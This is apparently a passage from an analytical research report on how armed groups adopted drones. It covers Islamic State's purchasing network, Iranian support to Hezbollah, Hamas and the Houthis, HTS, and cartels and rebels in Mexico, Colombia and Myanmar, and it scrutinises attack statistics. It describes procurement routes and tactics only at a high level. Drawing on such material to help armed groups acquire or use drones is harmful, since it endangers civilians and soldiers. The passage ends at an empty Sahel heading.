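Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) gives a fuller account of the same work. Between December 2016 and September 2019, its investigators examined 28 quadcopters of one Chinese make that Iraqi forces had recovered. They traced seven to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan, but could not establish how any of the seven got from there to Islamic State. One distributor had sold 150 drones to a company in Dubai, which said it resold them one at a time for cash and kept no record of the buyers. The investigators contrast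 this with the group's purchases of chemicals for explosives, in which a few buyers placed large orders, which were easier to notice than single drones bought in many shops.

### The IBACS network

The nine North American companies on Rassler's list sold to a network run by Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had lived in Britain and moved to Raqqa in 2014. He and his older brother owned a group of small technology firms, most named some variation of IBACS, with headquarters in Wales and an office in Dhaka. The brothers used some of these firms as fronts, including one that advertised payment systems for restaurants. Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan ordered equipment for drones and rockets, usually under a false name. Much of it went to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that Islamic State then held.

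The orders were legal, but some were odd enough for a seller to have noticed. On 24 March 2015 one company accepted twelve identical orders for drone parts, together worth more than $16,000, all for delivery to Şanlıurfa. Conflict Armament Research found that a luxury car-hire firm in Istanbul paid over $18,000 for one of the network's purchases, and that several parcels were addressed to the owner of a small mobile phone shop. The shop's owners were arrested in 2015. One denied any dealings with Sujan, and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the family knew whom it was supplying.

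There is little evidence for the common view that IBACS supplied Islamic State's bomber drones. An FBI agent told Rassler that the 2014–2015 purchases were probably meant for a project to counter the coalition's drones. The evidence that drones were bought for attacks is later and consists mostly of police claims. After an air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police arrested his associates in Britain and Bangladesh, his brother set up a new company in Spain. Spanish police say he used it to send drones and components to Syria. They arrested him in September 2017, and Danish police detained a man they accused of shipping drones through Turkey. In 2020 a Spanish court convicted the brother of a different offence, sending money for a planned attack in the United States.

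The network is known partly by luck. Its purchase records became public through the prosecution of a man in Maryland who had received more than $8,000 from the brothers for that attack and never bought a drone. Rassler thinks other, unexposed networks probably existed.

### Forms, brigades and workshops

In January 2017 the researcher Vera Mironova, who was travelling with an Iraqi military unit, obtained 21 documents from a former Islamic State building near Mosul University. They date from about 2015 and comprise eleven equipment lists, six receipts, two permission letters and two mission reports. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) published an analysis of the documents. The analysts believe they are genuine, but warn that such a small set may not be typical of the whole programme.

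The mission reports use a standard four-page form. The operator had to choose one of six mission types, two of which were attacks, then name the crew and give the location. Checklists for the aircraft and the tool case followed, and on the last page the operator marked the flight as a success or failure and could add comments. The two surviving reports record training flights in different Iraqi provinces. Each carries the heading of a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. In a letter from October 2015, a provincial governor asked the committee to give his aviation unit whatever it needed.

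Reporters found similar papers elsewhere in the city. According to The National's *ISIL develops its drone tactics in the skies over Mosul*, these included handwritten instructions for operators to report daily on their missions and monthly on the difficulties they had met. By then, forces in Mosul had found about six sites where the group stored or modified drones.

This bureaucracy probably helped the group grow quickly by spreading lessons, since a committee that collects reports from several provinces can change the training or equipment for every pilot. The group also already had a system for producing weapons. Conflict Armament Research had found that the group's factories made rockets and mortars to central specifications, with quality inspectors and regular reports on output. The drones dropped small munitions that the group was already making for other uses, so arming a quadcopter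 took little extra work. An industry expert quoted by the Combating Terrorism Center thought a "sophisticated high schooler" could manage it.

The equipment lists also show that the planners in 2015 did not foresee which drones would work. They asked for airframes for small fixed-wing aircraft but no quadcopters, which later carried out most of the bombing. Because the programme bought cheap equipment on the civilian market, it could change its plans.

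Foreign recruits supplied some of the skill. Two of the fighters named in the documents were Bangladeshi, while the Combating Terrorism Center's collection of more than 4,500 Islamic State personnel records included only three Bangladeshis. Sujan's network may explain the higher share in the documents, but the numbers are so small that it could be chance.

Islamic State's money and organisation achieved much less when the consumer market had no finished product to sell. In 2015 Sujan's network bought plans for a jet engine, apparently for a large, fast drone. Two years later a clearance team found a home-made jet engine of a different design in a Mosul hospital complex, and its condition suggests that technicians had tried and failed to start it. Conflict Armament Research also found that in 2015, two years before the group's quadcopter bombing peaked, its weapon designers contracted suppliers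 of cameras and machine-vision software, which interprets images, to build a system for tracking aircraft. The investigators think it may have been intended for an automatic anti-aircraft weapon. They reported in 2020 that most of these projects had never appeared on the battlefield. There is no sign that Islamic State ever used the tracking system in combat.

### Few deaths, much disruption

US military officials believed the drone bombs had killed somewhat more than a dozen people by September 2017. If that is roughly right, fewer than one in ten of the 262 recorded attacks killed anyone. The death toll may be too low, because Iraqi press reports describe a single attack with drones and rockets in February 2017 that killed 11 civilians in eastern Mosul. Estimates of the injured are even less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul said in February 2017 that his hospital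 alone was receiving at least ten people a day wounded by drones.

Deaths from the bombs also do not account for all the harm the drones caused. Drones helped mortar and rocket crews correct their aim, and in Mosul pilots used them to direct the drivers of suicide car bombs through the streets. The victims of those attacks do not count as drone casualties, although the drones may have contributed more to the fighting in this way than by dropping munitions.

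The drones caused considerable disruption for a time. Thomas said that on the day of the 70 drones the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt", and that his side could respond only with small arms. Soldiers used to American control of the sky had to watch for aircraft that were too small and flew too low for fighter jets to deal with. A Mosul resident described checking the sky every second before leaving the house. Islamic State, according to captured accounts, was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The Pentagon began a $700 million programme against small drones, though that money was also meant to counter the drones of other groups and countries.

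The drones did not change the outcome in Mosul, which Iraqi forces retook in July 2017, a few months after the drone attacks peaked. Rassler's judgement that the drones took local control of the air away from the coalition for a limited period, but did not kill many people, seems right.

### Why the attacks stopped

The fall was steeper than the figures suggest, because the 60 to 100 a month in spring were attacks, while the seven in September were sightings of any kind. Journalists leaving the front lines may explain some of the drop, but hardly most of it. The drop had four likely causes, which overlapped in time.

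Counter-drone defences are the weakest explanation. The bombing began before the coalition had fielded much equipment against it, and attacks near Raqqa were still frequent in June. A leading manufacturer also blocked its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria, though Islamic State reportedly got around some of the restrictions. Defences protect only the area around them, so better equipment would at first have moved the attacks elsewhere.

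An interruption of supply does not fit the dates of the decline in drone use well. Islamic State had lost the border town nearest to Şanlıurfa by late 2015, and an air strike killed Sujan that December, yet the bombing peaked more than a year later. By the time of the arrests in Spain and Denmark, the drones had almost disappeared from the battlefield. The Singapore distributor did tell Conflict Armament Research that its sales to the Dubai company peaked at about 100 drones a month in late 2015 and 2016 and then declined. Even if many of those drones were going to Islamic State, sales could equally have fallen because the group was shrinking and needed fewer of them.

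Coalition attacks on the programme itself are a better explanation. In summer 2017, US aircraft destroyed several drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. The timing fits, and the US military thought the strikes worked, though it was assessing its own campaign.

Yet the loss of territory explains more than the strikes do. The group lost its workshops, training grounds and tax revenue, and the battles in which drones were most useful ended. Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault found that the group used drones mainly in large urban battles, where enemy troops gathered in known places within a few kilometres. Fighters in hiding have fewer such targets and more reason not to reveal where they are.

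Later events support this explanation. Islamic State kept fighting as an insurgency, and the quadcopters anyone could buy improved each year. If air strikes on workshops had been the main obstacle, the group could have bought new drones and started again. But Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault attribute only nine drone attacks to it in the region between July 2018 and October 2021, and none from then until they completed their study in 2022.

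### The same purchases without land

A group without territory could copy Islamic State's purchasing more easily than its steady bombing campaign, which depended on the land Islamic State held. Sujan's associates bought from Britain and Spain, under the laws of countries that were fighting Islamic State, and their network recovered from the death of its leader.

The behaviour of supporters in Europe points the same way. Those who had access to drones and were in contact with the group allegedly sent the drones to Syria and did not use them in attacks at home. Rassler (2016), in *Remotely Piloted Innovation*, found no drone plot by an individual inspired by Islamic State outside Iraq and Syria, and two years later he still knew of no such attack in the West. The absence of such attacks may reflect the group's priorities as much as its limits, since its leaders wanted the drones at the front.

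Rassler's 2016 study also found that all four groups with an established drone programme at that time held territory. Groups may need territory to sustain drone use, though four cases are too few to prove it, and territory alone is clearly not enough. One of the four was Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which later became Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham and fought in the same war as Islamic State. Rassler expected its drone programme to grow, but Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault left the group out of their 2022 comparison because they saw no evidence of a large or lasting programme.

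The Islamic State case is least informative about a small cell that wants to attack once. Such a cell doesn't need mission forms or a steady supply of aircraft, and it can copy a method that Islamic State worked out itself and advertised in its videos. It could adopt drones in much less than three years. But the record of 2014 to 2018 contains no example of such a cell succeeding, so any estimate of its adoption lag has to come from other cases.

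## Getting drones and training from a state: Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham

The quadcopters that Islamic State bought could attack targets a few kilometres away. Yemen's Houthis, who are backed by Iran, have sent drones as far as Israel, up to 2,600 km from Yemen. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, has also armed Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza and several Iraqi militias. By contrast, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian rebel group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, built up its drone force mostly by itself and reportedly got help from a state, Ukraine, only weeks before it won.

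### What a sponsor supplies that a shop does not

The fullest account of Iran's help is The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, a 2026 study that draws on more than 250 interviews and on records of seized cargo. It describes five stages. Iran first courts a group with money and small arms, then trains its fighters. If the group proves capable and loyal, Iran gives it weapons that strike at a distance, and may later teach it to build them. In the last stage, the group trains others. Most groups never progress to building long-range drones.

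The most visible benefit of state support is range. The Ababil, the simplest one-way attack drone that Iran gives its allies, can fly about 200 km, roughly six times as far as the best consumer drones. Iran also provides designs, and advisers who may stay with a group for years. Promising recruits go to Iran or Lebanon for technical education. From 2017 to 2024 Iran and its allies controlled a corridor through Iraq and Syria to Lebanon, which let them move weapons and use Syrian air bases for training and tests. Islamic State's buyers, by contrast, had to send parcels through other countries' customs.

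Armed groups need the skills to keep drones flying as well as the drones themselves. In 2005 a Lebanese businessman told American diplomats that Iran had given Hezbollah three drones. One had crashed after its first flight and another needed repair by an Iranian technician, which left one fit to fly. Designs and training also remain useful longer than a delivery of aircraft. After Israel and others repeatedly intercepted finished weapons bound for Gaza, Iran began running courses of several months that taught Hamas engineers to make weapons from parts and materials they could buy.

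### Hezbollah

Hezbollah first learned about drones when Israel used them against it. In September 1997 it used video intercepted from Israeli surveillance drones to ambush a commando raid, killing 12 soldiers. It probably started its own drone programme soon afterwards, and its experiments date from around 2000. In November 2004 it flew one of its three Iranian drones over northern Israel, the first known military use of a drone by a non-state group.

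The step from scouting to successful attack took much longer. During the 2006 war Hezbollah sent at least three drones into Israel, one carrying about 30 kg of explosives, and Israeli forces shot them all down. The U.S. Air Force's *Miniature Menace* dates the first successful attack to mid-2013, when a drone supplied by Iran reportedly dropped two small explosive devices on Syrian rebels, whereas The Century Foundation dates Hezbollah's armed drone strikes in Syria from September 2014. Hezbollah therefore took seven or eight years to get from its first armed flight to a successful one, even with a state's help.

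By the early 2020s Hezbollah had an estimated 2,000 or more drones, many of them home-built, and it carried out about 1,500 drone attacks in the regional war of 2023 to 2025. Israel then claimed to have destroyed more than two-thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and drones, and Assad's fall closed the group's supply corridor through Syria.

Hezbollah turned to a much cheaper weapon, the fibre-optic FPV drone, which trails a thin cable to its pilot and so has no radio link to jam. Fighting with Israel resumed on 2 March 2026, and later that month Hezbollah released its first video of such a drone hitting a tank, as Stracquadanio (2026) reports in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*. A military expert close to the group put the cost at $300 to $400 each. The drones appear to be made locally from civilian parts.

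*Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) calls FPV drones Hezbollah's main weapon against Israeli soldiers. It reports that the group had claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks by mid-August, or about 13 a month. The rate in the earlier war was probably nearer 100 a month, although that figure comes from ACLED's records rather than Hezbollah's claims. Even at the lower rate, the drones have caused Israel difficulty. Footage described in *Israel's military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah's latest threat* (Diamond, 2026) shows them striking the weak spot of a tank and hitting air-defence equipment, though Hezbollah presumably publishes only its successes.

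Nobody has documented where Hezbollah learned to fly FPV drones. Some analysts think Russian expertise reached it through Iran. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the Center for Naval Analyses in Washington, thinks Russia probably trained Iranians on small drones, but says of Hezbollah's FPV pilots that "they're learning themselves". This evidence suggests that Hezbollah got its FPV drones in much the same way as a group without a state sponsor would. However, it already had engineers whom Iran had helped to train and two decades of experience with aircraft, which may explain how quickly the new drones appeared.

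### Hamas

Hamas progressed even more slowly. Its members were discussing the use of model aircraft as bombs by 2003. In 2005 Israel broke up a cell that was trying to bring drone technology to the group from the United Arab Emirates, and in 2012 it bombed suspected drone workshops in Gaza. During the 2014 war Hamas flew at least two drones over Israel, which shot both down. One carried what looked like four missiles, but they may have been dummies.

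Hamas had more difficulty getting drones, partly because Israel blockades Gaza and could bomb anything it found there. Hamas also fell out with Iran in 2012 by backing the uprising against Assad, Iran's ally, and Iran froze relations until about 2017. In 2016 gunmen killed Mohammed Zouari, the Tunisian engineer who had led the drone work, in an attack widely attributed to Israel. Iranian designs still reached Hamas, which built a smaller version of the Ababil to suit a short war front and a besieged territory.

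On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small commercial drones to drop explosives on cameras, observation towers and communications equipment along the Gaza border, which left Israeli commanders partly blind while fighters broke through. Hamas also launched 35 one-way attack drones that it had named after Zouari. The commercial drones seem to have contributed more to the breakthrough, and Islamic State had used the same method six years earlier. Iran's training may have helped Hamas to plan and coordinate the assault, but a group without a sponsor could have bought the commercial drones.

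### The Houthis

The Houthis advanced faster than any other group that Iran has supported. In September 2014 they seized Sana'a, Yemen's capital, and with it much of the army's stock of missiles and many of the soldiers trained to use them. Saudi Arabia began bombing them in March 2015, but Iran reportedly sent a large quantity of weapons by air and sea before the Saudis could close the ports and airports.

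In 2017 the Houthis began attacking Saudi air-defence batteries with drones based on the Ababil. The next year they claimed to have hit Dubai's international airport, about 1,200 km away. It is doubtful that they did, but a UN panel later estimated that the drone model they named could fly 1,500 km. In January 2019 a Houthi drone killed several Yemeni officials. *The use of drones by nonstate actors* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2019) describes this as the first known precisely targeted drone operation by a non-state group. By 2024 the Houthis had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea and at Israel.

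The Houthis may not have carried out the best-known attack they claimed. *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland 2025) reports that 18 drones and seven cruise missiles struck a Saudi oil-processing plant in September 2019, briefly stopping about 5% of the world's oil supply. Most Western analysts assumed that Iran had some part in it. According to the Century Foundation, the Houthis claimed two attacks on Saudi oil facilities that year, at least one of which was probably launched from Iraq. The September attack is therefore not reliable evidence of when the Houthis first carried out a long-range strike.

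Commercial parts have since replaced much of what Iran used to deliver. In the first year of the Yemen war, complete Iranian weapons made up 37.5% of the items that navies, border forces and others intercepted on the way to the Houthis. By 2024 the share was below 14%, and most of the rest were components and raw materials. About 60% of the identifiable contents of the Houthis' Ababil-type drone come from China and 15% from Iran, despite Western sanctions on Iranian drone suppliers.

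Seizure records cover only the shipments that were caught, so if inspectors became better at finding parts in ordinary containers, the share of complete weapons among seizures would fall even if Iran were sending as many as before. In DW's *How drones transformed Iran's relationships with its proxies* (2026), the arms researcher Wolf-Christian Paes says that Iran's allies now build their own drones with parts mostly from other countries. He contributed to The Century Foundation's study, so his view doesn't independently confirm it.

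### Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham

HTS started by copying Islamic State's armed quadcopters, then used the territory it held in Idlib, in north-western Syria, to develop something larger. Its drone unit, the Shaheen Brigade, had been experimenting for about ten years by the time Assad fell, according to Dass (2024) in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force*. One of its earliest recorded attacks targeted a Russian air base in Syria in 2019, and six more followed by the end of 2023. The deadliest killed more than 100 people at a military academy in Homs in October 2023. Most observers attribute it to HTS, but the Syrian government blamed unnamed terrorist organisations.

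Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) was preparing a much larger drone programme than its seven attacks in five years suggested. McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, reports that the group began producing drones as early as 2019, in small workshops spread across Idlib so that one air strike could not destroy them all. Its engineers studied captured Russian and Iranian aircraft, and its pilots trained on simulators before they flew. HTS's military commander told Maucourant Atallah (2024) that the group had spent nearly four years getting ready, and that its preparations included a secret drone unit. During the offensive of late 2024, the Shaheen Brigade made up to 20 strikes a day, according to Charles Lister, a Syria specialist whom Dass cites.

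The Ukrainian help came at the end of this process. On 10 December 2024 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators four or five weeks earlier. It cited unnamed people familiar with Ukrainian operations abroad, whose account is summarised in Russia Matters' *Ukraine Helped Syrian Rebels Deliver Blow to Russia* (2024). Reuters noted that Russia had already made a similar accusation without giving evidence, and that Ukraine had "categorically" rejected it. A week before the Post's story, The National (2024) called the idea unfounded, partly because HTS had been attacking the Russian air base with drones three years before the war in Ukraine. Those earlier attacks show that HTS did not need Ukraine to start using drones, but they are little evidence of whether Ukraine later helped.

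Western intelligence officials thought the aid played only a modest part in Assad's fall, but they were judging the whole campaign, in which his army largely collapsed. The aid could have had a greater effect on the drone war. At 20 strikes a day, 150 drones would last more than a week, and the offensive took less than two weeks. HTS also had pilots who could learn from the Ukrainians at once. If the report is right, Ukraine may have provided a good share of the FPV drones that HTS flew, but five weeks would not have been enough to create HTS's drone workshops and trained units.

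### Speed and reach compared

| Group | State help with drones | First known experiments or flights | First successful attack | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Iran | around 2000 | 2013 or 2014 | about 200 km or more |
| Hamas | Iran, with a break from 2012 to about 2017 | by 2014 | October 2023 at the latest | short |
| Houthis | Iran and Hezbollah | 2017 or earlier | 2019 at the latest | up to 2,600 km |
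| HTS | Ukraine, reportedly, in late 2024 | about 2014 | 2019 to 2023, depending on the attack counted | about 50 km |
| Islamic State | none | 2014 | 2016 | a few kilometres |

These dates give little support to the idea that state sponsors help groups adopt drones faster. Hezbollah took more than a decade to get from experiments to a successful attack, while Islamic State took about two years. Much of the difference is due to timing, since Hezbollah began before there was a consumer drone market and Islamic State could start with a product that already worked. The Houthis launched their first drone attacks roughly three years after capturing Sana'a. Islamic State took about as long to first kill someone with a drone after commercial drones became accessible.

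Sponsorship made a far larger difference to the drones' range. HTS's largest drones are thought to reach about 50 km, and no group in the table without a long-term sponsor has exceeded that. The Houthis' drones can fly about 50 times as far. Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* summarises a study of two attack databases that reached a similar conclusion. The study found that Iranian-backed groups have progressed furthest and use military-grade drones in precision strikes, while terrorist groups without a sponsor are more like Mexican cartels, relying on modified commercial drones and scattered suppliers.

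The comparison can't show how much Iran's help contributed, because Iran chooses which groups to help. It invested heavily in the Houthis only after they had shown they could take and hold territory. A group that can do that would probably have built a respectable drone force anyway, though it is hard to see how its drones would have reached Israel from Yemen without Iranian designs.

### How sponsored groups teach others

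Hezbollah went on to train others itself. Yemeni sources, one of whom called the Houthis "Nasrallah's baby", told The Century Foundation that Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, decided to train and arm the Houthis in the 2000s, while Iran was still building ties with the Houthis' rivals as well.

The Century Foundation also collected reports of about 40 drone training events between 2010 and 2024. In 2010 they all took place in Iran, under Iranian instructors. From 2015 half took place in other countries, and Hezbollah ran or helped to run courses for other groups. These percentages are not precise, because the reports average fewer than three events a year and leave out secret courses. The figure for 2010 may rest on only one or two courses. The general shift is credible, though, because it fits the careers of Hezbollah commanders who spent years in Yemen.

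Evidence that the Houthis are now teaching al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, is weaker. In September 2024 security forces in the Yemeni port of Mukalla arrested a Somali who confessed to being a member of al-Shabaab. He said he had arranged for its fighters to travel to Yemen, where they were learning basic tactics, bomb-making and the use of drones, and had overseen visits to Somalia by Houthi operatives looking for launch sites. A confession to security forces hostile to the Houthis is not strong evidence. It matched rumours already circulating among Yemeni, Somali and other regional intelligence services, but those services may have been repeating one another.

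ADF reports that al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Somali branch are both working with the Houthis to develop drones, but still use drones mainly for scouting. The US military publishes ADF and fights both groups, so it has no obvious reason to understate the threat. Contact between the Houthis and al-Shabaab looks likely and some drone training plausible, but neither source describes an al-Shabaab attack with a Houthi-designed drone.

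The Houthis may also have passed a design to a state. In July 2025 Sudan's state arms manufacturer displayed a drone almost identical in outline to the Ababil, and officials allege that Houthi instructors have been working with Islamist factions in the Sudanese army. But Sudan once had an agreement with Iran to build a different Iranian drone, so the design could have come directly from Iran.

### What sponsorship does not explain

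Most groups that have drones got them without Iran's help. Chávez and Swed found that Iranian sponsorship made a group significantly more likely to adopt drones, but that ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Groups that attacked more intensively, and those in the drug trade, were also more likely to adopt them.

The two leading factors, alliances with other groups and state sponsorship, are hard to separate. The Houthis' link to Hezbollah counts as an alliance, but Iran financed and trained Hezbollah, so some of the apparent effect of alliances may come from state sponsorship. Large, successful groups also attract both allies and sponsors. Because Chávez and Swed count any use of a drone, their result is better at explaining which groups get quadcopters than which get weapons that can cross a border. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research judged that many groups still could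 not obtain advanced military systems.

Sponsors also choose to withhold some kinds of support. Iran recruited Afghans and Pakistanis to fight in Syria, and the Afghans trained at the same sites as Hezbollah and the Houthis. Both forces received basic combat training and went to dangerous fronts, but Iran gave neither the means to build its own weapons. Southern Yemeni separatists, who fought against the Houthis in 2015, say Iran gave them only limited military support once it became clear that they did not share its ideology. Iraqi militias close to Tehran have received long-range drones but not the ability to make them, perhaps because Iran can send supplies straight across the border.

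Iran also seems to have been careful about sharing its most capable one-way attack drone, the Shahed-136, which has stayed mainly with Iran and Russia. It appeared in Houthi hands in January 2021, but there is no conclusive evidence that the group has used it.

Supplying drones gives a sponsor some control over how far a group advances, but only while the group depends on deliveries. Iran can refuse to send Shaheds, but it cannot take back a design or what an engineer has learned. Neil Quilliam of the London think tank Chatham House told DW that Tehran now has to coordinate a growing number of capable groups whose interests only partly overlap.

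## Learning from other fighters and from the internet: Mexico, Colombia, Myanmar and the Sahel

Mexican cartels, Colombian guerrillas, Myanmar's resistance forces and most armed groups in the Sahel never had a sponsor like Iran. They used drones that anyone could buy, and learned from videos, other fighters and a few people with special skills how to fly and arm them. Some spread drone attacks across a country within two or three years. The published counts, especially the Mexican ones, are easy to misread.

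### Mexico

The cartels had been scouting with drones for up to four years before they began attacking with them, by Brookings' dates. In April 2021 Mexico's defence secretary said that criminal groups had used explosive-laden drones against police and soldiers in at least three states, according to KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas. He cited a strike in Aguililla, Michoacán, that had wounded two police officers. The army did not admit until August 2024 that cartel drones had also killed soldiers, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*.

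Most accounts of the growth in drone attacks in Mexico cite army figures of 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. These figures come from slides in Gobierno de México's *Informe de Seguridad* (2023), which count improvised explosive devices, not attacks. The slides include devices that the authorities located or destroyed as well as those that went off, and give separate totals for devices on the ground, in vehicles and for drones. The last figure runs to 21 August, so it covers nearly eight months.

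Other accounts soon described the bombs as attacks. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) called them "incidents", but noted that the army had not made clear whether its totals covered only devices that failed to explode. Later that month a press clipping circulated by the lower house of Mexico's congress, the Cámara de Diputados (2023), gave the sum of the four figures, 605, as the number of attacks. Diálogo Américas, a magazine of the US military's Southern Command, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) also repeated the yearly figures as attacks. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) combined army records with those of ACLED and other analysts to count more than a thousand attacks.

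NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, found 221 armed drone incidents from 2021 to 2025 in ACLED's data, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Of these, 27 were deadly, killing 77 people. Semanario ZETA mistook all 221 for deadly incidents. The army's slides show 600 drone bombs for 2021 to August 2023 alone.

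One episode gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from counting bombs instead of incidents. In March 2024 a cartel called La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 attacks in three days. The summary of the NCITE study reports that it dropped more than 20 bombs, while Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), an account of a webinar by the same researchers, reports more than 40. That is between one and three bombs per incident. At that rate, 221 incidents would have used about 300 to 600 bombs in five years, but the army's count reached 600 in less than three.

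Some of the remaining difference must be bombs that were never used. In 2023 the authorities found a machine shop that made casings for them, and a raid on such a shop could add many devices to the army's total without any attack. The rest is probably attacks that nobody reported. Residents of parts of Michoacán told reporters that drones bombed them almost daily, and a year of that in one district would exceed NCITE's total for the whole country over five years. NCITE's 221 is therefore a minimum for the number of attacks, which could be higher or lower than the army's 605.

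The army's figures still give a rough idea of how fast drone bombing grew. Drone bombs rose from 107 in 2021 to 233 in 2022, a doubling time of about 11 months. If the later figure of 260 covers nearly eight months, the next doubling would have taken about 15 months. Treating 260 as a half-year total gives about 10 months and hides the slowdown.

But the army was finding more bombs of every kind. The number on the ground quadrupled from 2021 to 2022, and drone bombs made up 30% of all devices in 2021, 19% in 2022 and 32% in 2023. Much of the rise may therefore come from more searching, or from both sides using more explosives, and those percentages show no clear, steady shift towards drones.

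Curves for individual cartels are even less reliable. The NCITE study links 42 incidents to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana, but 136 of the 221 incidents are unattributed. La Nueva Familia's yearly count goes from 6 to 20 to 2, and most of the 20 incidents occurred on three days in March.

In October 2026 Mexico's current defence secretary, Ricardo Trevilla, said that drone attacks had fallen considerably, but he gave neither figures nor a period, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones*. Attacks have not fallen in Latin America as a whole. ACLED had recorded about 670 armed-drone events in the region since 2018, more than 72% of them after the start of 2025, according to a September 2026 report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. Attacks in Mexico could still have fallen, because much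 of the recent growth was in Colombia.

### Colombia

Colombian groups armed drones about as early as the cartels did, but rarely used them for years. In 2018 people in Tumaco, near the border with Ecuador, reported that armed groups were using drones to monitor illegal coca crops, according to the UN Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026). In 2019 the armed forces stopped two drones carrying explosives in the same town. ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted 0, 61 and 333 in those years.

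ACLED's figures are lower than the ministry's, even though ACLED also counts attacks on civilians and rival groups. The ministry's 61 and 333 are what it calls "effective attacks", and the 333 were all against state forces. ACLED's figures are probably lower because it needs a published source and merges several strikes on one place in one day, while soldiers report attacks to the ministry directly. If so, each count misses attacks that the other includes, and the true total for 2025 is above 333.

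The two counts are closer in growth rate than in total. ACLED's grew 3.9-fold between 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months, and the ministry's grew 5.5-fold, doubling about every five. UNMAS also cites 119 officially reported incidents for 2024. That figure appears to use a looser definition, so comparing it with the 333 gives growth of only 2.8 times.

Nearly all of Colombia's increase came from attacks in new places. The Guardian reports that, by ACLED's count, drone use spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The number of attacks per municipality rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6. The increase therefore mostly reflects more local units starting to use drones, or the same units moving around, rather than individual units intensifying their campaigns. By 2025 almost all the major armed groups were thought to have armed drones.

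UNMAS links the rise in 2024 to the suspension of a ceasefire that March, which is plausible because the groups again had soldiers and police to attack. It also thinks the groups were reusing old skills. Factions that rejected the 2016 peace agreement recruited former guerrillas with expertise in explosives, which ordinary drone pilots lack. Latin America Reports' *Drone attacks increasingly affect civilians in Colombia's conflict* describes drone bombs as the latest in a long series of home-made weapons. Groups also hire technicians to modify the drones and train new pilots on basic models.

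UNMAS is less convincing about the harm from drones. It attributes a rise in military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025 to drones, but the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so the 464 must have had other causes. It is also uncertain whether a drone brought down a police helicopter in August 2025, killing 13 officers, because UNMAS gives a minefield at the landing site as another possible cause.

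### Myanmar

After Myanmar's military seized power on 1 February 2021 and violently suppressed the protests that followed, some protesters took up arms. *The war from the sky* (ACLED, 2025) places the first report of their using a drone in the Sagaing region in December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups at over 600 places. That is about 50 a month, compared with fewer than four a month in the NCITE figures for Mexico. The ACLED count excludes strikes during active fighting, which ACLED records as part of the battle.

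Myanmar's resistance is made up of hundreds of armed groups, which partly explains the total number of recorded strikes. If 100 of them had flown drones, each would have averaged one recorded strike every two months. Myanmar is therefore better evidence of how many groups can adopt drones at once than of how intensively one group can use them.

Myanmar's new armed groups had popular support but hardly any rifles or ammunition, according to Arnold's *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026). They began with roadside bombs and turned to drones within months, because drones could reach fortified posts they could not otherwise attack. Drones were rare in Myanmar before the coup, but some people already had Chinese farm drones and knew how to fly them, which Arnold considers key to the quick start. The groups could get more drones across the long borders with China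 and Thailand. Many recruits were young city people who had grown up with consumer technology, and DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reports that tech-savvy students joined the older ethnic armies too.

Counting from 2013, these older armies took eight years or more to adopt drones, while groups founded in 2021 took months. Some of the best-armed ethnic armies were observing ceasefires until late 2023, when three of them launched Operation 1027, an offensive in northern Shan State. Resistance forces flew large numbers of drones in those battles. A soldier who had retreated from one of the battles told ACLED that the bombs fell "like rain".

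The attacks grew more ambitious in 2024. In April resistance groups sent drones at military sites in the capital, and in November they hit an airbase and an army base at Meiktila with 24 drones, damaging two aircraft. The attackers planned that operation for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones, some of them in trials. Resistance strikes became less frequent from late 2024, as the military jammed more drones and disrupted supplies.

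Myanmar's resistance groups got some of their money from the diaspora. They posted videos of their drone strikes, which raised funds and encouraged others to copy them. In October 2022, for example, a local defence force released footage of a drone strike and announced on Facebook that it had killed five soldiers, according to Fulcrum's *Resistance Forces in Myanmar*. Groups that could show results could pay for their next drones, so the videos partly made up for the lack of a sponsor like Hezbollah's.

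### The Sahel

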